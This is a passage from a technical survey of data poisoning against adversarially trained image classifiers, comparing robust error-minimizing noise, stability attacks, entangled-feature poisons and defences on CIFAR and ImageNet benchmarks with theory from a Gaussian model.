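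Adversarial poisons from a robust surrogate did little to standard victims, but REM, which also comes from a robust surrogate, works on them. REM doesn't have to overcome the robust features already in the image, and a standard victim can also use a signal sturdy enough for a robust one. REM is somewhat weaker against standard victims than ordinary error-minimizing noise, perhaps because a few sturdy patterns compete less well with the many fragile natural features that a standard victim can use.

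Doubling the radii gives similar results. With ε_p = 16/255 and ε_s = ε_v = 8/255, REM reduces the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.79% to 36.37%. Ordinary error-minimizing noise of the same size leaves it at 64.71%. The ratio of the radii thus matters at least as much as their absolute size, which fits the Gaussian picture.

### Other victim architectures

The noise transfers from a ResNet-18 surrogate to most other victims. With ε_p = 8/255 and both training radii at 4/255, Fu and colleagues obtained:

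| Victim | CIFAR-10, clean data | CIFAR-10, REM | CIFAR-100, clean data | CIFAR-100, REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 87.51% | 65.23% | 57.14% | 48.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.79% | 40.65% | 66.93% | 26.03% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 91.21% | 48.39% | 68.64% | 25.04% |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.27% | 81.48% | 53.73% | 54.48% |

ResNet-50 loses more accuracy than ResNet-18 itself, while VGG-16, which lacks skip connections, loses less. DenseNet-121 is almost unaffected. Fu and colleagues suggest that DenseNet-121 may be poorly suited to adversarial training, since its accuracy on clean data is the lowest, but they leave the question open.

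DenseNet-121 resists poisoning only when it trains adversarially on robust error-minimizing noise (REM). With standard training on REM, it reaches only 21.87% accuracy, according to Zhu and colleagues, and the CUDA poison seriously damages it even under adversarial training.

REM's weak transfer to DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 was partly due to the random seed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) retested REM in *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, and their supplement reports results for three seeds. DenseNet-121's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 64.65%, 68.01% and 82.38%, while ResNet-18's ranged only from 42.31% to 48.16%. On CIFAR-100, REM failed against DenseNet-121 with every seed.

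Using a DenseNet-121 surrogate makes the noise more effective against a DenseNet-121 victim, whose accuracy is then 60.51% on CIFAR-10 and 41.15% on CIFAR-100. Transfer evidently depends on more than matching the two models' training radii. On CIFAR-10, the DenseNet-121 victim still keeps more accuracy than a ResNet-18 victim does under noise from a ResNet-18 surrogate, and nobody has explained this difference.

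### What the random transformations contribute

REM differs from ordinary error-minimizing noise in having an adversary and in averaging over transformations. The results of Fu and colleagues allow a comparison of all four combinations on CIFAR-10, with ε_s = 4/255 where there is an adversary:

| Noise | Standard victim | Victim with ε_v = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (ordinary error-minimizing noise) | 13.20% | 88.62% |
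| Transformations only | 15.18% | 89.15% |
| Adversary only | 18.55% | 89.41% |
| Both (REM) | 27.09% | 48.16% |
| No noise | 94.66% | 89.51% |

Without the transformations, REM gives no protection against the robust victim. It fails even at ε_v = 2/255, half the radius it was made for, where the victim reaches 91.76% accuracy. Yet it still ruins the accuracy of a standard victim that crops and flips its images in the same way. So it is the victim's combination of transformations and an adversary that destroys the noise, since neither the transformations nor the surrogate's adversary does so alone.

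Robust error-minimizing noise is ineffective against robust victims, even though the min-min-max objective optimizes it to withstand perturbations of size ε_v and uses a matching robust surrogate. This is a problem for the simplest version of the robust-feature explanation, in which a pattern only has to withstand perturbations of that size.

The explanation can still hold if it accounts for everything the victim does to an image. Random crops shift each image by up to four pixels, which blurs a fine pattern when the victim averages over many views. The remaining signal may be too faint to exceed ε_v, although a standard victim can use even a faint signal. A robust feature would then have to survive the crop, the flip and the perturbation together. This is plausible, but it means that robustness depends on the whole training procedure and not only on the radius.

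The ablation also allows another explanation, because it removes transformations from both the surrogate's training and the noise step. A surrogate that always sees the same uncropped images may become robust only on those images, and its gradients may then be a poor guide to the victim's.

Two later experiments with standard victims give conflicting hints about what REM changes. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) trained victims on several kinds of noise, then moved the noise from one image to another and checked whether the victim predicted the label that belonged to the noise. It did so for at least 88% of images with synthetic patterns and the neural tangent attack, but for only about 18% with REM. The REM victim had therefore learned something that depended on the image as well as the noise, unlike the free-standing pattern in the empty coordinates of the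 Gaussian model.

Noise that modifies an image's own shapes would behave this way. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that REM concentrates on edges in photographs of faces, whereas ordinary error-minimizing noise and adversarial poisons mainly reduce brightness. One would expect a robust model to use features like edges.

JPEG compression, however, weakens REM more than it weakens ordinary error-minimizing noise. In tests by Liu, Chen and Zhang, light compression (quality 90) lets a standard victim of REM recover to 67.21% accuracy, while a victim of ordinary error-minimizing noise stays at 25.75%. REM's objective doesn't include JPEG compression, and being robust to small worst-case perturbations on one surrogate doesn't make a pattern robust to other kinds of change.

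### Whether the noise or the surrogate has to be robust

The REM loop uses the adversary twice, once when the poisoner updates the noise and once when they update the surrogate. Liu and colleagues removed it from each step in turn. They also replaced it in the noise step with random perturbations of the same maximum size, which is their method, stable error-minimizing noise (SEM). The victims are ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 at 4/255.

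| Perturbation in the noise step | Surrogate's training | Victim's accuracy | Time to make the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (REM) | Adversarial | 46.72% | 22 hours |
| Adversarial | Standard | 88.28% | 15 hours |
| None | Adversarial | 37.90% | 6 hours |
| Random (SEM) | Adversarial | 30.26% | 6 hours |

Protection disappears when the surrogate is given standard instead of adversarial training, but improves when the adversary is removed only from the noise step. Liu and colleagues conclude that REM succeeds because the surrogate is robust, and that the most computationally demanding part of the algorithm weakens protection.

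The Gaussian model predicts part of this. A linear surrogate's gradient points the same way at every image, so attacking the image before computing the gradient doesn't affect the noise. Attacks during the surrogate's training do change the noise, because they determine which features keep their weight. The model doesn't explain why the attack in the noise step is harmful.

Liu and colleagues argue that the adversary's perturbations are too similar during this step, so the noise withstands only that narrow set and fails against the more varied perturbations in the victim's training. Random perturbations are more diverse and take less compute. A comparison of attacks gives this explanation some support, because the poison became much weaker as the attack got stronger. REM held the victim's accuracy to 40.95% when made with single-step FGSM, to 48.16% with PGD, and only to 80.87% with APGD,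 a stronger adaptive attack. But if the surrogate's training also used these different attacks, the noise step may not be the only cause.

They also report that the strength of the protection has a correlation of 0.96 with the surrogate's robustness and −0.59 with the noise's robustness. These figures are weaker evidence than the ablation because they come from snapshots taken at different points of the training loop, and any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate.

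In the main comparison at ε_v = 4/255, SEM reduces accuracy to 31.92% on CIFAR-10, 20.25% on CIFAR-100 and 37.82% on the ImageNet subset. It improves on REM by a large margin on CIFAR-10 but by less than four points on the ImageNet subset. Like REM, SEM is weak against DenseNet-121, which keeps 77.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It also has no effect on a VGG-16 victim on CIFAR-100, where REM had at least some.

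Liu and colleagues included a small face-recognition test with ten people and 1,020 training photographs. At ε_v = 4/255, SEM and REM both reduced accuracy from 50.56% to about 11%, close to guessing. Ordinary error-minimizing noise reduced it to 19.72%, so a poisoner may not need a robust surrogate with this little data.

### A dispute over the objective

Fang and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the surrogate by a different route. They argue that the objective in Fu and colleagues' paper differs from the released code. As they read it, the objective's inner min-max produces the noise and its outer minimization then trains a standard surrogate, whereas the code attacks the noisy images once more before each surrogate update. A victim trained at 4/255 reached 88.70% accuracy when they implemented their reading of the paper and 48.16% when they used the released code.

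The charge of inconsistency is doubtful. Minimizing the min-max value over θ means training the surrogate on the attacked images, and the pseudocode in Fu and colleagues' paper already contains the attack that Fang and colleagues describe as an addition. Fang and colleagues' experiment is still useful as an ablation. With the adversary removed from the surrogate's training, they got 88.70%, close to the 88.28% that Liu and colleagues got.

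Their own method has two stages. The poisoner first computes ordinary error-minimizing noise on the current surrogate, with no adversary. The surrogate then trains adversarially on the noisy images, with a penalty on its predictions for the clean ones:

(1/K) Σₖ ( Fₖ(x; θ) − 1/K )²

Here K is the number of classes and Fₖ is the surrogate's probability for class k. The penalty is smallest when the surrogate assigns every class the same probability on clean images, as a fully poisoned victim should.

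With ε_p = 8/255 and ε_s = 4/255, the method gives these accuracies for ResNet-18 victims trained at 4/255:

| Dataset | Clean data | REM | Fang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.51% | 48.16% | 23.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.50% | 27.35% | 23.00% |
| ImageNet, first 100 classes | 66.62% | 41.66% | 31.64% |

A standard victim on CIFAR-10 falls to 12.71%, so the method avoids REM's loss of strength against standard training.

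Without the penalty, the procedure is nearly the same as the variant of REM for which Liu and colleagues measured 37.90%. The penalty may therefore account for much of the drop to 23.12%, although the two figures come from different implementations. One reason to expect the penalty to help is that a surrogate that recognizes clean images encourages noise that strengthens their natural features, and strengthening those features barely harms a victim in the Gaussian model. A surrogate that can't use those features pushes the noise toward signals absent from clean data.

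The advantage over REM depends heavily on the surrogate's architecture. Averaged over five CIFAR-10 victims trained at 4/255, the accuracies are:

| Surrogate | REM | Fang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 57.0% | 34.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 49.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 67.2% | 60.2% |

The gap is 23 points with ResNet-18, the architecture used in the main experiments, but only two with ResNet-50. The main experiments also used the random seed on which REM did worst. With the other two seeds, the ResNet-18 gaps are 12 and 21 points, so the improvement is real but smaller than in the main experiments.

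The pseudocode for this method contains no random transformations, which would contradict the finding that REM fails without them. The running time suggests the actual code includes them. Fang and colleagues report 5.6 hours on CIFAR-10, but the printed steps need only about twice as many gradient computations as ordinary error-minimizing noise, which takes 0.4 hours.

### Reruns with more robust victims

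The original experiments with ε_p = 8/255 stop at a victim radius of 4/255. In 2026 Zhu and colleagues tested the noises on ResNet-18 victims with radii up to 8/255 and compared them with their own attack, MI-UE, which makes the features of poisoned images more alike within each class. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Victim radius ε_v | Clean data | Error-minimizing noise | REM | SEM | MI-UE |
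|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 94.45% | 24.17% | 22.94% | 14.78% | 9.95% |
| 2/255 | 91.95% | 52.81% | 30.64% | 19.41% | 17.39% |
| 4/255 | 89.77% | 84.29% | 39.45% | 29.77% | 31.79% |
| 6/255 | 87.54% | 85.42% | 81.91% | 86.82% | 45.55% |
| 8/255 | 85.10% | 84.57% | 85.99% | 85.99% | 70.56% |

REM and SEM noise still works when the victim trains at a radius of 4/255 but fails at 6/255, which is three quarters of ε_p. If the surrogates were trained at the customary 4/255, some of this failure may come from the mismatch between the surrogate's and victim's radii. A poisoner could raise ε_s to 6/255, but ε_p would then exceed it by only 2/255, leaving the noise little room to lower the surrogate's loss. A victim can therefore defeat both noises by training at 6/255, though this lowers its accuracy on clean data by about seven points.

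MI-UE complicates the conclusion that the surrogate must be robust. Its objective contains no adversary, and its surrogate undergoes standard training on the noisy images. Even so, it matches SEM at 4/255 and is the only noise in the table that still does serious damage at 6/255. A robust surrogate helps error-minimizing noise survive adversarial training, but a poisoner can also achieve this by optimizing directly for consistency within each class.

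A simple pattern shared across images isn't enough to make noise work against an adversarially trained victim. Liu, Chen and Zhang use a linear surrogate to make noise in under a minute, and a standard ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data reaches only 12.77% accuracy. Networks pick up the noise's pattern easily, and it carries over from one image to another. Adversarial training raises the victim's accuracy to 78.15% at 2/255 and to 83.36% at 4/255, the latter three points below the result for clean data. MI-UE shapes the features inside a deep network, while the linear surrogate can only shape pixels, which may be why adversarial training counters the linear noise much more easily.

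## Poisons that lower the victim's robustness instead of its accuracy

Tests of robust error-minimizing noise have mostly measured the victim's natural accuracy, although people usually train adversarially to get a robust model. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao et al.) introduced the stability attack, which aims to lower the victim's robust accuracy. Its poison makes an adversarially trained victim more accurate on clean images but much easier to fool.

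### The attack

With θ(δ) for the parameters that the victim learns from the poisoned data, the poisoner's objective is

maximize over δ: E[ max over ‖δᵃ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(F(x + δᵃ; θ(δ)), y) ], subject to ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε_p for every i

Here δᵃ is the perturbation that an attacker adds to a clean test image. Tao and colleagues set the poison radius, the victim's radius and the test-time attacker's radius all to 8/255. ADVIN needed a poison radius four times the victim's, and robust error-minimizing noise (REM) usually uses one twice as large as the victim's. Tao and colleagues suggest that an organization might use their attack when it releases internal data for peer review but doesn't want competitors to train robust models on the data.

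The attack has two steps:

1. Train a ResNet-18 surrogate adversarially on clean data for ten epochs, at the small radius ε_s = 2/255, and freeze it.
2. For each image, run 100 steps of PGD with the sign reversed, lowering the surrogate's loss on the true label.

The result is a form of error-minimizing noise, but the surrogate never trains on it, and no adversary is involved in computing it. Tao and colleagues call the noise hypocritical, a term from their earlier paper *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020), which perturbed test images so that a bad model would classify them correctly and pass an inspection. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 90% noisy labels classified 9.8% of clean images correctly but 100% of the perturbed ones. They also found that adversarially trained models are much easier to force into the right answer than into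 a chosen wrong one. A poisoner with a robust surrogate therefore has a reason to lower the surrogate's loss instead of raising it.

### Four theorems from the shrinkage rule

Three of the paper's four theorems concern the Gaussian model, and all three follow from the shrinkage rule. A victim that trains at radius ε_v weights each feature by its mean in the training data, shrunk toward zero by ε_v. Suppose the poisoner and the test-time attacker both have radius ε.

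- **Theorem 1.** The poisoner moves every feature by ε against the label, so the means become 1 − ε and η − ε. Training at ε gives the strong feature a weight of 1 − 2ε, which is positive if ε < 1/2. The weak features get no weight, because |η − ε| ≤ ε whenever ε ≥ η/2. The victim uses only the strong feature and is robust.
- **Theorem 2.** The poisoner moves every feature by ε toward the label, so the means become 1 + ε and η + ε. Training at ε subtracts exactly what the poisoner added. The weights are 1 and η, which is the fragile classifier that standard training finds on clean data.
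- **Theorem 3.** On the same data, training at ε + η gives weights of 1 − η and 0, so the victim is robust again. At any smaller radius, every weak feature keeps a positive weight.

Moving the means toward the label thus cancels ε of the victim's radius. For ε_v ≥ ε, the victim learns the classifier that it would have learned from clean data at radius ε_v − ε. With η = 0.05, d = 1200, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the results are:

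| Victim radius ε_v | Weight on the strong feature | Weight on each weak feature | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 97.7% | 14.7% |
| 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 97.4% | 26.0% |
| 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 93.7% | 60.2% |
| 0.15 | 0.95 | 0 | 84.1% | 81.6% |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0 | 84.1% | 81.6% |

A victim trained on clean data at any of these radii would have 84.1% natural and 81.6% robust accuracy. The poison raises natural accuracy by almost 14 points and lowers robust accuracy by 67 points. When the data has less noise (σ = 1/3), the fooled victim's robust accuracy is below 0.1%, while the robust classifier's is 99.7%.

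Theorem 4 applies to any data and any poison of radius ε. Write p for the perturbation that the poisoner added to x. A victim that trains at 2ε searches all perturbations ξ of the poisoned image up to that size, including ξ = δ − p for every δ of size at most ε. Therefore

max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ 2ε of L(f(x + p + ξ), y) ≥ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)

Half of the victim's radius is for undoing the poison, and the other half is for the test-time attack. If the test-time radius is zero, the victim needs a radius of only ε, and the inequality reduces to the bound in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. The bound is exact in the Gaussian example, where the victim that trains at radius 0.2 is 81.6% accurate both under attacks of size 0.2 on its poisoned data and under attacks of size 0.1 on clean data.

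### Results on CIFAR-10

The victims in the table are ResNet-18 models trained adversarially at 8/255. AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, is the most reliable of the robustness tests. The last two rows come from a separate comparison, in which Tao and colleagues averaged their noise over random image transformations, as REM does.

| Training data | Natural accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
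|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.17% | 50.63% | 46.99% |
| *Learning to Confuse* | 81.25% | 48.25% | 44.79% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 83.67% | 50.74% | 47.25% |
| Neural tangent attack | 82.99% | 49.17% | 45.36% |
| Adversarial poison, standard surrogate | 77.35% | 49.95% | 46.13% |
| Hypocritical noise | 88.07% | 37.61% | 35.44% |
| REM | 85.63% | 35.40% | 33.09% |
| Hypocritical noise, averaged over transformations | 87.60% | 34.89% | 32.79% |

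Hypocritical noise lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.55 points and raises natural accuracy by 5.90 points. The older poisons lower robustness by at most about two points. On real images, hypocritical noise only partly cancels the victim's radius. If it cancelled the radius fully, as in the Gaussian model, the victim would have performed like a standard model, with 94.23% natural accuracy and 0% accuracy under PGD.

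The results of Tao and colleagues only weakly support their conclusion that their noise is reliably more effective than REM. The gap under AutoAttack is 0.30 points over three runs, less than the standard deviation of their own results, and REM does more damage under two of the weaker attacks. Their noise is clearly faster to compute, taking 36 minutes compared with 22.5 hours for REM. Its similar effectiveness fits the finding from REM's ablations that the surrogate's robustness matters more than the adversary in the noise step.

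Tao and colleagues' results show that REM lowers a victim's robust accuracy by about 14 points when the victim trains at 8/255. In Zhu and colleagues' reruns at the same radius, a victim that trained on REM had slightly higher natural accuracy than one that trained on clean data, so natural accuracy alone would suggest that the noise had failed.

One explanation covers both findings. When ε_p is well above ε_v, a poisoner can plant patterns that clean test images lack, so the victim's natural accuracy collapses. When the radii are equal, the victim's training removes any planted pattern, so the poison can only strengthen features that already predict the label, which help on clean test images but fail under attack.

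### Other datasets, architectures and a test of the features

The attack also works on three other datasets. For comparison, Tao and colleagues used the same slightly robust surrogates to make adversarial poisons. Each cell shows natural accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Clean data | Adversarial poison | Hypocritical noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.95% / 50.50% | 87.50% / 42.48% | 96.06% / 35.43% |
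| CIFAR-100 | 56.15% / 24.30% | 52.14% / 22.71% | 62.22% / 18.74% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 49.34% / 18.54% | 49.52% / 16.83% | 55.92% / 12.53% |

The adversarial poison is weaker everywhere, as Theorems 1 and 2 predict, but on SVHN it still lowers robustness by eight points and natural accuracy by more than six. The Gaussian model has no features of intermediate strength, which such a poison might weaken or reverse.

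Noise from a ResNet-18 surrogate transfers to other architectures with little loss of effect. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD fell by 12.3 to 13.6 points for VGG-16, GoogLeNet, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2 and Wide ResNet-28-10, compared with 13.0 for ResNet-18. Natural accuracy rose for all of them, by as much as ten points for VGG-16. Even DenseNet-121, whose natural accuracy REM barely changes, lost 12.3 points of robustness. The noise probably transfers more easily than a planted pattern because it strengthens features that victims would tend to learn anyway if their training didn't suppress them.

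Tao and colleagues checked that the victim had learned more non-robust features by repeating the random-target relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. A new model trained on the relabelled images reached 56.77% accuracy on clean test images when the perturbations came from the poisoned victim, and 27.46% when they came from a victim trained on clean data. Although the poisoned victim had gone through full adversarial training, by this measure its features are closer to those of a standard model, for which Ilyas and colleagues obtained 63.3%. Leaked robust features may account for part of both accuracies, but wouldn't easily explain the 29-point gap.

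Mixing clean data into the training set weakens the attack. The victim's accuracy under PGD was 41.51% with 10% of the training set clean and 46.98% with 40% clean. A victim trained on the clean 10% alone would have had 30.65%. The poisoned images are therefore still useful, even for robustness, and an attacker who wanted to make them useless would need a different poison.

### Why the best surrogate is only slightly robust

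Of the surrogate radii that Tao and colleagues tried, 2/255 damaged the victim most. They chose slightly robust surrogates by analogy with the Gaussian model, where the standard classifier is already a little robust because a perturbation smaller than η can't reverse a weak feature. The choice doesn't follow from the theorems, since every surrogate in the model with ε_s below η produces the same noise.

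In this model, a fully robust surrogate is a poor choice because the noise it produces doesn't change the weak features, which the test-time attacker needs the victim to rely on.

To see why a standard surrogate might also do worse, suppose the noise strengthens a feature in only a share s of a class's images. The feature's mean rises from η to η + sε_p, and a victim with ε_v = ε_p keeps the feature only if η > (1 − s)ε_p. With s = 3/4 and ε_p = 8/255, η must exceed 2/255. The victim will ignore weaker features despite the noise, and the test-time attacker can't reverse features with a natural mean above 8/255, so the poisoner should strengthen those in between.

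A surrogate trained with ε_s = 2/255 does not use the features below the lower limit, but a standard surrogate does. Because each pixel can move in only one direction, noise that strengthens those features leaves less room to strengthen the others. Nobody has measured s, so the match with 2/255 only illustrates the trade-off and does not predict the best radius.

The same noise is weak against a victim with standard training, which keeps 75.92% natural accuracy, compared with 22.72% under error-minimizing noise in the same test. This is probably because the noise reinforces features that still predict the right class at test time. The stability attack can't reduce the robustness of standard victims anyway, since they have none.

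Robust surrogates failed in the experiments of Fowl and colleagues, and Tao and colleagues attributed this to the use of poisons that raise the surrogate's loss. That explanation is unlikely for standard victims, but it fits adversarially trained ones. On SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, poisons that lower the surrogate's loss reduce the robustness of adversarially trained victims more than poisons that raise the same surrogate's loss.

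### Training the victim at a larger radius

Theorem 3 suggests that a victim can recover by training at a radius somewhat above ε_p, and Theorem 4 suggests that it never needs a radius more than twice ε_p. Tao and colleagues searched this range on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training and two variants, TRADES and MART. They also tried adding noise to the images, blurring them and changing them in other ways, while keeping the victim's radius at 8/255.

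| Training data and method | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, ε_v = 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Hypocritical noise, ε_v = 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| The same, with random noise | 87.62% | 36.25% |
| The same, with Cutout (masking part of each image) | 88.26% | 37.61% |
| The same, with Gaussian smoothing | 83.95% | 40.07% |
| Hypocritical noise, ε_v = 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |
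| Hypocritical noise, TRADES, ε_v = 12/255 | 79.63% | 47.83% |
| Hypocritical noise, MART, ε_v = 14/255 | 77.29% | 47.67% |

A victim that adversarially trains on the poisoned data at a radius of 14/255, 1.75 times the poison radius, is at least as robust as one that trains on clean data at 8/255. Its natural accuracy is about two points lower than the clean-data victim's and eight points lower than if it had trained on the poison without a countermeasure. Smoothing is the most useful of the image changes but recovers less than half of the lost robustness.

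Adversarially trained victims recovered their natural accuracy from the older poisons with a training radius about half the poison radius. To resist hypocritical noise, they need a training radius well above the poison radius, because the noise adds to features already in the data and training has to cancel both the noise and those features.

The loss of accuracy looks small partly because the poison's noise offsets some of the larger radius. A victim that enlarged its radius as a precaution, on data that turned out to be clean, would lose more. For adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10, *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu et al.) reports a natural accuracy of 80.59% at 8/255 and 60.15% at 16/255, the radius that Theorem 4 calls for. The theorem's guarantee is also weak in this range, because a model that misclassifies 40% of unperturbed images has an adversarial risk of at least 40%,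 so the bound can't be lower than that.

Adversarial training leaves less accuracy to lose on larger datasets. Fowl and colleagues cite a fall from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 trained adversarially on ImageNet, even before the radius is enlarged to counter poisons. Tao and colleagues add that finding a suitable radius takes many training runs, and that robust learning at large radii may need much more data. A victim that tunes its radius on natural accuracy will choose the wrong one, because natural accuracy falls as the defence begins to work.

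A poisoner can also use changes that aren't bounded in the norm the victim trains against. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) attach a small visible sticker to every training image to lower both natural and robust accuracy. The sticker changes few pixels but may change them by any amount. Theorem 4 doesn't help a victim whose ℓ∞ radius is too small to remove the sticker, and a radius large enough to remove it would also let the adversary erase the rest of the image. The sticker's visibility suits its proposed use as a notice against unauthorized collection but would expose an attacker who wanted to stay hidden.

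### Later tests of stability attacks

Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, tested hypocritical noise, REM and ordinary error-minimizing noise on CIFAR-10, with a victim radius of ε_v = 4/255 and a poison radius of ε_p = 8/255. All three reduced the victim's robust accuracy on clean test data. Ordinary error-minimizing noise had no effect on robustness in Tao and colleagues' experiment, where the two radii were equal. Its effect here is further evidence that the ratio of the radii matters. On CIFAR-100, increasing the radius of hypocritical noise while keeping the victim radius fixed lowered robust accuracy.

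They also measured the robust generalization gap, which is how much worse a model does under attack on new data than on its training data. This gap is normally large in adversarial training. When they poisoned the test set in the same way as the training set, the effective attacks made the gap smaller, and the strongest versions of hypocritical noise reduced it most. An upper bound they prove on the gap may explain this, because it depends on the data distribution and shrinks when the poisoned data is easier to classify robustly. However, the proof assumes smooth losses, which networks with ReLU units don't have, so it supports the experimental results but doesn't fully explain them.

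The narrower gap makes the poisoning harder for the victim to detect. If the victim holds out part of the poisoned data for validation, the model will appear to generalize unusually well under attack. It also has high natural accuracy on clean images. Only an attack on clean test images reveals the damage, and the victim may not have any images it knows to be clean.

*Deferred Poisoning* (2024) lowers robustness in a different way, by raising the curvature of the trained model's loss so that small input perturbations increase the loss sharply. A survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), lists robustness attacks as a separate category from attacks on performance and fairness, and includes a scheme that degrades robustness while preserving normal performance. Natural accuracy can also fall when the poisoning and adversarial training radii are equal. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) lowered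 it by 13.31 points on CIFAR-10 with both radii at 8/255, in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*

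## Poisoning an adversarially trained victim at equal radius

In the early 2020s, researchers widely believed that a poison could do little harm to natural accuracy if the victim trained adversarially at a radius at least as large as the poison's. The bound in *Better Safe Than Sorry* and most experiments supported this belief. ADVIN and robust error-minimizing noise (REM) had lowered natural accuracy only with poison radii at least twice the victim's, and the stability attack, which uses equal radii, raised natural accuracy. The belief has lasted, and *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) still treats perfect adversarial training as removing availability attacks in theory.

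Wen and colleagues challenged the belief with an attack called entangled features (EntF). Wen's 2024 dissertation, *(Un)Trustworthy Data in Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes this work in detail.

### Pushing and pulling features

Earlier poisons mostly add or strengthen patterns that the victim then relies on too much. EntF is designed to make images of different classes resemble each other, so that the victim has less to learn from them. The idea comes from attacks on labels. If an attacker labels some dogs "cat" and some cats "dog", a model has trouble telling the two apart. A poisoner who can't change the labels has to mix the features instead.

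The poisoner first trains a ResNet-18 surrogate adversarially on clean data, usually at ε_s = 4/255. Write h(x) for the output of its second-to-last layer, and μ_y for the average of h over all clean images of class y. There are two versions of the attack:

- EntF-push: maximize over δ: ‖h(x + δ) − μ_y‖₂, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε_p
- EntF-pull: minimize over δ: ‖h(x + δ) − μ_y′‖₂, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε_p, where y′ is the nearest other class

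Push moves an image away from the centre of its own class without choosing a destination. The surrogate's features mainly tell classes apart, so leaving one class probably brings the image closer to others. Pull chooses a destination for each image, which takes longer because the poisoner has to compare the image with every class centre. Both use 300 steps of PGD.

Reversing the push objective draws each image toward the centre of its own class and raises the victim's accuracy from 84.88% to 88.72%, much as hypocritical noise does. Wen also plots the features of the poisoned images, and the classes overlap. But those features come from a clean robust model like the one the poisoner attacks, so the plots don't show what the victim learns.

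### Results at 8/255 against 8/255

These are natural accuracies on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 victims, with both radii at 8/255:

| Training data | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 84.88% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 84.91% |
| Adversarial poison, standard surrogate | 83.11% |
| REM | 84.21% |
| Hypocritical noise, robust surrogate | 86.56% |
| ADVIN | 86.76% |
| EntF-pull | 72.99% |
| EntF-push | 71.57% |

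EntF-push lowers the victim's accuracy about seven times as much as the best earlier poison in the comparison does. The victim would do equally well if it discarded 83% of the clean training set and trained on the remaining 8,500 images. This is a large loss, but a model with 71.57% accuracy is still useful, so the poison may not be enough for someone who wants to stop scrapers from training on their photographs.

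Accuracy also falls from 59.50% to 47.29% on CIFAR-100 and from 51.95% to 41.32% on Tiny ImageNet. The poison transfers well from the ResNet-18 surrogate to other architectures, including DenseNet-121, which REM barely affects under adversarial training:

| Victim | Clean data | EntF |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.88% | 71.57% |
| ResNet-34 | 86.58% | 73.05% |
| VGG-19 | 75.99% | 64.66% |
| DenseNet-121 | 87.22% | 74.35% |
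| MobileNetV2 | 80.11% | 67.21% |

A larger victim radius doesn't help either. A victim of hypocritical noise can recover its robustness by training at 14/255, but a victim of EntF gets less accurate as its radius grows from 4/255 to 16/255, with the usual ε_p = 8/255:

| Poison radius ε_p | ε_v = 4/255 | ε_v = 8/255 | ε_v = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 90.31% | 84.88% | 73.78% |
| 4/255 | 84.37% | 79.25% | 69.35% |
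| 8/255 | 75.39% | 71.57% | 63.73% |
| 16/255 | 50.27% | 60.29% | 53.03% |

Even a victim adversarially trained at twice the poison radius loses 10 points of accuracy. Stopping early doesn't help, because accuracy rises steadily throughout training but ends lower than it would without the poison. Victims trained with TRADES and MART, two variants of adversarial training, also lose accuracy.

Wen then tried defences designed for this attack. Removing images that overlap with another class recovered less than one point of accuracy. Pulling the poisoned images back toward their own class centres, using knowledge of the exact algorithm, raised accuracy to 75.32%. But a victim needs a good feature space to find those centres, and it has only poisoned data to build one from. If it already had a clean robust model, it could use that instead.

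### Scattered targets work better than fixed ones

Much of the damage doesn't depend on the new losses. With the same robust surrogate, an ordinary untargeted attack, which raises the cross-entropy loss on the true label, lowers the victim's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 72.86%, 1.3 points higher than with EntF-push. The feature loss matters more on the harder datasets, where the victim's accuracy under the untargeted attack is 50.45% on CIFAR-100 and 45.47% on Tiny ImageNet.

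ADVIN uses fixed target classes and fails completely at this radius, although at ε_p = 32/255 it worked only with fixed targets. Fixed targets produce a consistent pattern, which the victim can remove at equal radius. They also leave the classes fairly easy to separate, since all the poisoned aeroplanes change in the same direction. Scattering a class's images among several others probably produces more overlap, and overlap doesn't require the victim to learn anything false.

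### Why the bound still holds

The bound caps natural risk on clean data at the adversarial risk on poisoned data for every classifier, including one trained on EntF. A victim that misclassifies 28.43% of clean images must therefore misclassify at least 28.43% of images poisoned in the same way when an adversary perturbs them again by up to 8/255. So an attack at equal radius can do much harm only if it keeps the victim's adversarial risk on poisoned data high.

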